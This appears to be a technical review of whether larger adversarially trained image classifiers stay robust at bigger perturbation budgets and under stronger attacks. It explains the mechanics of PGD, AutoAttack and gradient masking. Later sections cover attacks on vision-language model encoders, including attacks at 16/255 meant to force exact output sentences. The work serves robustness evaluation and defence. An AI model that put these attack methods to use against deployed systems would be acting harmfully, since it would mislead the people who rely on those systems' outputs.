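# Robustness of larger adversarially trained image classifiers to bigger perturbation budgets and stronger attacks

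## How robustness is trained and measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a network can generalise well to new images and still fail on near-copies of images it gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a fast method for making such images and trained the network on them. This is the core of adversarial training, which perturbs the images at each training step, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's loss and then trains the network on the perturbed versions.

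Adversarial training has outlasted most rival defences, but it uses only one size limit and one attack, which must take little compute because it runs on every batch. A network that resists that attack might still fail when the changes to the image are larger, or when a stronger attack searches for changes of the same size. Whether larger networks do better in either case has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures robustness.

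Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, usually input to networks at 224 × 224 pixels.

### The objective and the attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

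$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst allowed change to the image. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters for which even the worst change does little harm.

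The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker may change every colour value of every pixel, each by at most ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so budgets are usually written as fractions of 255. The usual budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the same two for their public leaderboard of robust models. These budgets assume that no allowed change alters what the picture shows, which is only roughly true and becomes less so as the budget grows. From a small human study, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that about a tenth of the images a strong attack produced at 8/255 no longer fitted their original label.

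Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is a projection back into the budget. One step is easy to follow on a single colour value. Say the original value is 100 and the budget is 8, so the attacker may put it anywhere from 92 to 108, and say that earlier steps have brought it to 107.

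1. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to this value, for instance +0.003. Raising the value would raise the loss.
2. The sign function throws away the magnitude and keeps the direction, +1.
3. With a step size of 2, the value moves to 109.
4. The projection pulls it back to 108, the nearest allowed value.

If the gradient had been −0.003, the value would have moved to 105 and the projection would not have changed it. Each step moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in this way at once. Taking the sign suits the ℓ∞ budget because each value has its own allowance, so there is no reason to move one less than another. PGD-k means k such steps, typically from a random starting point inside the budget. The 2014 method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

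After the attack, the trainer takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because it shows that a small step against the gradient at the inner maximum lowers the whole objective. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

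Adversarial training takes more computing time than normal training because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10, and report that this makes a training iteration take about nine times as long as a normal one. On ImageNet, where the images and often the networks are bigger, researchers use fewer steps. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes training against a 2-step attack and testing against a 40-step one, and Singh, Croce and Hein also trained with 2 steps in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). An ImageNet model is therefore typically trained against a much weaker attack than the one used to test it.

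Many networks in this field use TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). It trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for the largest difference the attacker can create between the network's outputs on the clean image and a perturbed copy. Giving the penalty more weight trades clean accuracy for accuracy under attack. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lifted accuracy under attack from 27% to 51% and cut clean accuracy from 91% to 82%.

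Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric reason why network size matters for robustness. A straight boundary may be enough to separate two sets of points, but once each point becomes a box of half-width ε, the boundary has to curve around the boxes, and a more curved boundary needs a network of higher capacity. When trained against PGD, some of their smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, although they learned well on clean data.

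### Robust accuracy as a survival function

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. It is usual to quote it at one budget, but it is really a function of the budget, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network is wrong already. Then

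$$R(\varepsilon) = \Pr[\,d(x) > \varepsilon\,]$$

R(ε) is the share of images whose nearest misclassified point lies farther away than ε. It has the same form as a survival function in medical statistics, which gives the share of patients still alive after time t, with perturbation size in place of time. R(0) is the clean accuracy, and R(ε) cannot rise as ε grows. It must eventually become low for any classifier, because an attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out.

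The survival form gives a meaning to the comparison between a budget and its double. An image that is robust at 2ε is also robust at ε, because an attacker with more room can do everything that an attacker with less room can. The images with d(x) > 2ε are therefore a subset of those with d(x) > ε, and the definition of conditional probability gives

$$\Pr[\,d(x) > 2\varepsilon \mid d(x) > \varepsilon\,] = \frac{R(2\varepsilon)}{R(\varepsilon)}$$

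So the ratio is the chance that an image robust at ε is also robust at 2ε. When ε is the training budget, this ratio is the network's retention at twice the training budget. Retention at any larger budget is the robust accuracy at that budget divided by the robust accuracy at the training budget, under the same attack.

A successful attack proves that a misclassified point exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a better search might have found it. Every attack therefore gives only an upper bound on R(ε), and computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Measured retention is a ratio of two upper bounds, so it is not a bound on true retention and can be too high or too low. Suppose R(ε) is 48% and R(2ε) is 20%, so that true retention is 42%. A mediocre attack that measures them as 50% and 25% would overestimate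 retention at 50%. An attack that was poor at ε and good at 2ε would underestimate it.

Comparing networks at a single budget can also mislead about which is better. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network had 62% robust accuracy, while one trained with a provable-robustness loss had 57%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 8% and the other had 27%. Such reversals above the standard budget look rarer among stronger and more recent models, at least under ℓ∞. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared 30 robust models across budgets and observed one pair of ℓ∞ curves, both for ImageNet models, that crossed beyond the reference budget. However, all ten of their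 ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places under ℓ∞ as the budget varied.

### What it means to keep more

Even when the curves do not cross, "the larger model keeps more of its accuracy" is ambiguous. For example, a hypothetical small model might have 50% robust accuracy at the training budget and 25% at twice that budget, while a large model has 56% and 30%. The large model loses more percentage points (26 versus 25) but keeps a larger share of its accuracy (about 54% versus 50%).

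The large model's lead has shrunk from 6 points to 5 because it lost 26 points while the small one lost 25. Yet its retention is higher, 54% against 50%. Both calculations are correct, so someone could cite the lead to argue that scale helps less at large budgets, or cite retention to argue the opposite.

If size made no difference to retention, both models would keep half of their robust accuracy, and the 6-point lead would shrink to 3. The actual lead is 5 points, so the larger model retains more. In general, the larger model has the higher retention exactly when the ratio of its robust accuracy to the smaller model's grows with the budget (here from 1.12 to 1.20), which can happen even as the difference in points falls. That difference is probably more useful to an operator who cares how many images are misclassified. Retention is a better test of whether robustness extends past the budget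 used in training.

Retention can mislead because each model's percentage refers to a different set of images. If the large model's extra 6 points at ε come from images that it classifies correctly only up to perturbations slightly larger than ε, it will lose those images once the budget grows. Its retention will then be lower than the small model's, even if it is at least as accurate at every budget. Something similar can happen in practice. Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curves of two networks on simple datasets changed slope close to the training budget, which they interpreted as a possible sign of overfitting to that budget. It is safest to report the accuracies alongside any ratio.

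### A bigger budget and a stronger attack

A bigger budget lets the attacker change the image more, while a stronger attack searches better within the same budget. Both lower the measured accuracy, but only a bigger budget lowers the true R, because the network has to withstand larger changes. When only the attack improves, the drop shows how much the earlier measurement overestimated R.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues illustrates the second case. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

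More steps do not cure every weakness of PGD, though. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and built AutoAttack to get around both. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts at 2ε and halves at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving the search resumes from the best point found.
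- Auto-PGD on a margin-type loss, the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, where PGD looks for the highest loss inside the budget. It too aims at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack is a random search of 5,000 queries. It uses the network's output scores and no gradients at all.

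The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The case for the margin loss comes out of the formula for the cross-entropy gradient. Write z for the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities p. Then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is extremely confident, p is nearly 1 for the correct class and nearly 0 for every other class, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. Rounding can then make the computed gradient exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in, and the image is counted as robust. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 can produce this effect without making the network any harder to fool, because it makes the probabilities more extreme but changes no decisions. This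 is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause measured robustness to exceed actual robustness.

The untargeted form of the DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, which is the thing an attacker has to overturn, and the denominator cancels the scale. Suppose the top three logits are 500, 100 and 50, with the correct class first. Cross-entropy is numerically flat there, because the rival's probability is about e⁻⁴⁰⁰. DLR is −400/450, or −0.89, and it would have exactly the same value if the logits were 5, 1 and 0.5.

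Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack's loss function, as a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues shows. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%. Croce and Hein measured 79.7% robust accuracy with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which would have made it by far the most robust model of its day. Switching to the margin loss lowered that to 41.2%, and the full ensemble of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

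A margin loss still needs usable gradients, which some networks do not provide. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues later reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. AutoAttack, like any other attack, gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, usually a much tighter one than other attacks give.

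These two cases are extreme, and both come from unusual defences. Attacks disagree far less on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The PGD-to-AutoAttack gap measures this disagreement as robust accuracy under a specified PGD attack minus robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for the same network at the same budget. The PGD attack has to be specified because the gap depends on which one is used. The 40-step PGD on a margin loss that Bartoldson and colleagues used as a low-compute test for their scaling laws tends to give robust accuracy about 1 point higher than AutoAttack does, while PGD on cross-entropy can give a higher figure on the same network. A change in the gap between model sizes is therefore weak evidence of an effect of size if the PGD attack changed too.

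### RobustBench

The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy at the fixed budgets, and it includes only networks on which AutoAttack has a fair chance of working. Their gradients with respect to the input must generally be nonzero. The forward pass must be deterministic, so that the same image always gets the same answer, and it must not contain an optimisation loop, which would make backpropagation very compute-intensive or impossible. Entries also need a public paper. The maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves and mark an entry as unverified if its developers have not shared the trained network.

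Two further rules deal with AutoAttack's own failures. The software prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat those that do. A separate column records the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved on the model, so outsiders can correct an entry downwards. The ranking covers performance at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 4/255, but not at other budgets such as 16/255.

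### The networks and their sizes

On CIFAR-10 the usual architecture is the wide residual network, a convolutional network whose blocks add their output to their input. WRN-28-10 has a depth of 28 layers and ten times the channels of the basic design, which comes to 36.5 million parameters according to *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). The parameter count grows roughly with depth and with the square of the width. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes, spanning a factor of about fifty:

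| Network | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 6 |
| WRN-40-4 | 9 |
| WRN-82-4 | 20 |
| WRN-28-12 | 53 |
| WRN-58-12 | 122 |
| WRN-82-12 | 178 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 |
| WRN-82-16 | 316 |

ImageNet work has moved to two newer families of models. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and relates them through attention, the mechanism behind language models. A ConvNeXt is a convolutional network redesigned along the lines of a transformer. Both come in sizes labelled T (tiny), S (small), B (base) and L (large), and the largest vision transformers are labelled H (huge) and g (giant). A larger size can mean a deeper network or a wider one. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), ConvNeXt-S has the same channel widths as ConvNeXt-T but three times as many blocks in its third stage, while B and L keep the depth of S and widen the channels.

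The robust ViTs and ConvNeXts of Singh and colleagues have roughly 20 to 110 million parameters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trains a ViT-g with around a billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest of those models, on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image dataset much larger than ImageNet.

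## The view that scale gives robustness that carries over to new attacks

Optimists about scale expect a larger adversarially trained network to be a smoother classifier, whose extra robustness also holds against attacks absent from training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which trained a network of a billion parameters, concludes that scaling up model, data and training time together "fortifies the model against unseen attacks during training". The case for this view combines two theoretical arguments about capacity with that network's results.

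### Why robustness should need a large network

Mądry and colleagues made the older, geometric argument that a decision boundary curving around whole boxes of images needs a larger network than one separating points. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and 2³⁰⁷² corners, and the attacker may choose any corner.

Their experiments fit the argument only loosely. With PGD training, making a residual network ten times wider raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean images and from 43.7% to 45.8% under PGD attack. After normal training, the same wide network had only 3.5% accuracy under PGD. Width therefore gave almost no robustness by itself, and with adversarial training it added only 2.1 points under attack, compared with 7.9 on clean images.

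Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made a more general argument, which doesn't depend on any particular architecture or attack. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. A low constant means a smooth function. For n training examples in d dimensions with partly random labels, they proved that a model with p parameters that fits the data better than the noise should allow must satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

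$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed as the input dimension d grows, takes about nd.

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Under the theorem's assumption about the data (isoperimetry, which holds for instance for points spread evenly over a sphere), its value at a random input rarely differs from its average by more than about L/√d.
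2. To fit random labels, the function must differ from its average by much more than that, and in the right direction, on many of the n inputs. The probability of this is around exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ appreciably. For one of them to fit the data by luck, p has to be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

ImageNet has 1.28 million training images (n) and 150,528 colour values per image (d), so nd is about 1.9 × 10¹¹, or 190 times the parameter count of the largest network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have colour values, so the realistic threshold is lower, though how much lower is uncertain. An optimist can reasonably infer that ImageNet models are still too small to be smooth and that more parameters should help.

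However, the law rules out a smooth fit for small networks without guaranteeing one for large networks. For CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million. The largest wide ResNets have more parameters than that and still misclassify many images under attack at 8/255. The law also assumes that the model fits noise in its training labels, and a network trained on each of a billion web images only a few times may never do that.

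### The step from smoothness to larger budgets

Smoothness would explain robustness beyond the training budget. Let m(x) be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If the margin falls by at most K per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than m(x)/K can make the network misclassify x. The training budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger network with a lower K would be more robust at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

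Adversarial training doesn't minimise K, though. It only lowers the loss inside the training budget. Imagine two networks with a margin of 10 on some image, both trained at 4/255:

- In the first, the worst-case margin falls by 0.5 for every 1/255 of perturbation. It is 8 at 4/255 and reaches zero at 20/255.
- In the second, the margin falls by 0.1 per 1/255 up to the training budget, and by 5 per 1/255 after that. It is 9.6 at 4/255 and reaches zero just before 6/255.

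The second network has the larger margin at the training budget, so it would normally have the lower training loss, but it is much less robust at 8/255. The optimistic view therefore also assumes that larger networks tend to end up like the first example, with a gentle slope that continues past the budget, and neither capacity argument shows this.

### How AdvXL reached a billion parameters

Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet models had about 200 million parameters, mainly because of the computation required. Training a robust network can take 3 to 30 times as long as training a normal one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* introduced AdvXL, a method that avoids most of this computation by splitting training into a long, lightweight stage and a short, intensive one.

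In the default version, pre-training uses images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels and a one-step attack. A vision transformer's computation depends on the number of patches, so halving the width and height cuts it by about three quarters. Fine-tuning then uses full 224 × 224 images and PGD-3, for at most a tenth of the pre-training time. Both stages train with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

A ViT-B on ImageNet had 39.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20 after pre-training alone, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning raised this to 52.5%. Using PGD-3 in pre-training as well as in fine-tuning doubled the pre-training computation and gave the same 52.5%. Fine-tuning with a one-step attack gave a slightly lower 50.6%.

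Most web images have a caption and no class label, so AdvXL needed another training signal. It used the text encoder from a CLIP-type model, which maps a caption to a vector that should lie close to the vector of a matching image. The text encoder stays frozen while the image encoder learns. For a batch of n images with vectors vᵢ and captions with vectors tᵢ, all of length 1, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

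where τ is a learned temperature. The loss is low when each image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and vice versa. The attacker perturbs the images to raise this loss, and the image encoder learns to match the captions anyway.

The record model, a ViT-g/14 with 1,013 million parameters, was trained on a longer schedule than the default. Training began with 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B at only 84 × 84 pixels (36 patches per image), with a 2-step attack. It continued with 38.4 million samples at 224 × 224, with a 3-step attack, and ended with 6.4 million at 336 × 336. The run took about 15 times the computation of the previous best model. Using full-size images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times more computation than this run.

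### AdvXL's results

The results below are AutoAttack accuracies on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Colour values range from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes to these values, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute changes. Models labelled "ConvStem" apply a few convolutions to the image before the main network.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
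| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 75.2% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Same ConvNeXt-L, tested at 336 × 336 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L (previous ℓ∞ record) | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The ViT-g beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. Its clean accuracy was only 5 points higher than that of Swin-L, another large transformer, so the drop in accuracy under attack shrank from about 19 points to 13. Sampling error on 5,000 images is well under a point, too small to explain this change.

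The ℓ2 and ℓ1 results are the best evidence here that robustness carries over to new attacks. The ViT-g was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, yet it beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. Both gains are larger than its gain under ℓ∞.

It is less clear that size produced these results. The ViT-g had the same training data and schedule as the smaller ViT-H, and scored only 1.2 points higher under ℓ∞, 0.6 under ℓ2 and 0.7 under ℓ1. Its ℓ2 accuracy was no higher relative to its ℓ∞ accuracy. Among the ConvNeXts, the L model had higher ℓ∞ accuracy than the B model but slightly lower ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy, although it also had a shorter training run. Testing the L model on larger images raised its ℓ2 accuracy by 9 points with no change to its parameters.

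### What other norms imply about larger ℓ∞ budgets

None of these figures measures the ViT-g's accuracy above its ℓ∞ training budget. The main text of *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports ℓ∞ accuracy only at 4/255, and the list of released models in the paper's repository has no larger budget either. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 results can't substitute for a test at a larger ℓ∞ budget, because an attacker under those norms can change only a few colour values by much more than 4/255. The next table gives the calculation for a 224 × 224 image.

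| | ℓ2 budget of 2 | ℓ1 budget of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Most values that can change by 4/255 each | 16,256 (10.8%) | 4,781 (3.2%) |
| Most values that can change by 8/255 each | 4,064 (2.7%) | 2,390 (1.6%) |
| Largest ℓ∞ budget that fits entirely inside | 1.3/255 | 0.13/255 |
| Norm of a change of 8/255 to every value | 12.2 | 4,722 |

An ℓ∞ attacker at 8/255 can change all 150,528 input values by the full amount. The resulting perturbation is six times the ℓ2 budget and 63 times the ℓ1 budget. Robustness to every ℓ2 perturbation of size 2 guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to 1.3/255, well below the training budget. At 336 × 336, the resolution of the ViT-g's last training stage, the guarantee would shrink to 0.9/255 because the same ℓ2 budget would be spread over more pixels.

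A network can also become more robust under ℓ2 and ℓ1 without improving under ℓ∞. Suppose the margin is close to linear around an image, with gradient g. An attacker with budget ε can then lower the margin by ε times a quantity that depends on the norm: the sum of the absolute entries of g under ℓ∞, the Euclidean length of g under ℓ2, and the largest absolute entry of g under ℓ1. If training spreads the network's sensitivity more evenly over the image, the length and the largest entry can fall while the sum stays the same, which would raise accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 but not under ℓ∞.

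The results are evidence against the worst possibility, that a network fails as soon as a few values leave the range it saw in training, but they provide little evidence about what happens when every value leaves that range at once.

### Size and the ImageNet record

There is broad evidence that larger models do better under a strong attack when the perturbation budget is the same as in training. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, has a copy of RobustBench's list of downloadable models. In all eight cases where one paper contributed several sizes of an ImageNet architecture, AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 rises with size. The ConvNeXts of Singh and colleagues, for example, go from 49.5% for T to 52.4% for S, 56.1% for B and 57.7% for L. They trained against an attack of only a few steps, so the benefit of size holds under a much stronger attack than the one used in training.

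A Swin-L tops that list with 59.68%. It was trained with the method from *MIMIR* (2023), which pre-trains the network to reconstruct partly hidden images from adversarially perturbed inputs. The list omits AdvXL's models, so its top entry is more than 11 points below the best published result. Ecosyste.ms last synchronised its record of the RobustBench repository in August 2025, and later entries may have changed the order.

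### Robust encoders from 2025 and 2026

More recent work at this scale has mostly trained image encoders for vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP, a ViT-H/14, adversarially from scratch on DataComp-1B. Without ImageNet training, it classifies ImageNet photographs by matching them to written class names. Its accuracy was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The 60.0% is about level with the old supervised record, but the test used only 1,000 images and two Auto-PGD attacks, so full AutoAttack would probably give a lower figure. The earlier robust CLIP models in the comparison had only a short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the best of them reached 42.5%.

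ΔCLIP's robustness carried over unevenly to other image collections. Under attack, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.0% on photographs of car models, but from 37.8% to 5.0% on satellite images.

Two studies tested AdvXL's encoders beyond their training budget of 4/255. In one of them, *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built the encoders into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and scored its captions by their similarity to human ones. When the budget for an ensemble of Auto-PGD attacks rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the average score on two captioning datasets fell from 54.1 to 33.0 with the ViT-H and from 57.7 to 35.1 with the ViT-g. Both kept 61% of their score at 4/255, compared with 51% for an encoder with light adversarial fine-tuning.

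Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added a smaller ViT-B adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. When the perturbation budget of a single Auto-PGD attack rose from 4/255 to 8/255, twice the training budget, the ViT-B kept 56% of its captioning score, while the ViT-H kept 77% and the ViT-g 76%. The larger encoders' advantage is encouraging for the optimistic view. But the ViT-B had also seen about a thousandth as many different images and had never trained on captions, and the ViT-H and ViT-g, whose training data matched, performed almost equally. These percentages are also only roughly comparable to retained classification accuracy, because they measure captioning.

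The training budget can matter a good deal when model size is fixed. Wang and colleagues built two vision-language models on ΔCLIP and trained them further on perturbed images, one with a budget of 4/255 and the other with 8/255. On a question-answering test at 8/255, the first had 43.9% accuracy and the second 52.4%. The team also ran attacks at 16/255 meant to make the models output one of six exact sentences. These attacks succeeded in 20.0% of trials on the first model and 3.3% on the second. Forcing an exact sentence is difficult, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the model still described the images correctly.

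McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, adversarially fine-tuned only the vision encoder of a much larger system, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that accepts images. Longer reasoning added little robustness before the fine-tuning, but the same increase helped substantially afterward. They attribute this to training data that better resembles the attacked images, and report that model scale does not explain their results.

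## The view that scale buys little and levels off

Sceptics about scale agree that larger adversarially trained networks tend to be more robust, but they expect each further gain to take far more computation than the last and accuracy under attack to level off well below 100%. Their main evidence is two studies of CIFAR-10 that fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from its size, its training data or the compute used to train it. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that training requires.

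### What ten times the compute buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 wide ResNets, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss function, the activation function, the length of training, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10) and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. They then sorted the runs into 19 bands by compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each band, and fitted a power law:

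$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute ((70/60)^100). That figure is very rough, because any exponent between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 30,000 to more than 20 trillion. Carbon emissions rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

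Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too expensive to repeat, so they have no confidence intervals. They also acknowledge that they failed to reproduce an earlier result, getting only 59.92% accuracy from a WRN-70-16 recipe with a published accuracy of 63.58%. Their runs spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, and over that range their law implies a rise of less than 3 points, which is smaller than this 3.7-point shortfall. If whatever caused the shortfall affected large runs more than small ones, the true exponent could easily be twice as high.

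The law also relates accuracy to compute, not network size. Training the same network with ten attack steps instead of one uses several times the compute. When the team trained a second model to predict accuracy from each run's settings, the most useful settings were synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Accuracy rose faster with compute when runs used synthetic data, and network size mattered more relative to the other choices.

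Better data can raise accuracy much more than the power law predicts. RobustBench lists a WRN-70-16 from 2020, trained without extra data, at 57.2% under AutoAttack, and another from 2023, trained with 50 million synthetic images, at 70.69%. Under the power law, the same gain would take more than a billion times the compute. The law therefore applies to one family of training recipes, and its exponent is of little use for predicting the effect of better data.

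### A law that separates size from data

The second study was designed to separate the effects of these factors. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. One member of their team had also worked on the first study. With minor exceptions, they used each image only once in training each network. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images match real ones statistically. The FID ranged from 1.65 for the best setting to 35.5 for the worst.

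They fitted the loss on attacked test images with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Image quality enters through the other two constants:

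$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16. Because η is positive, lower-quality images raise the loss floor E′. They also shrink the part of the loss that more images could remove, since ζ is negative.

A linear formula predicts accuracy under the 40-step PGD attack from the loss, L: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. It fits the observed runs closely (R² = 0.98). Putting the published constants into both formulas gives the following predictions.

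| Network | Training images | Loss | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million parameters | 100 million, FID 1.65 | 0.73 | 71.0% |
| Unlimited size | 100 million, FID 1.65 | 0.67 | 75.5% |
| Unlimited size | Unlimited, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited size | Unlimited, FID 0 | 0.48 | 89.8% |

Fewer than 5 of the 19 points between the first row and the last would come from making the network infinitely large. The rest would come from more and better images.

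Larger networks do better within the range tested. For a fixed dataset, going from 6 million to 316 million parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.097, equivalent to about 7 points of accuracy. The law probably underestimates this advantage when data are plentiful, because small networks did worse on large datasets than it predicts, and the team left those runs out of the fit. But the returns diminish quickly, since halving the size term takes 18 times as many parameters and halving the data term takes 20 times as many images.

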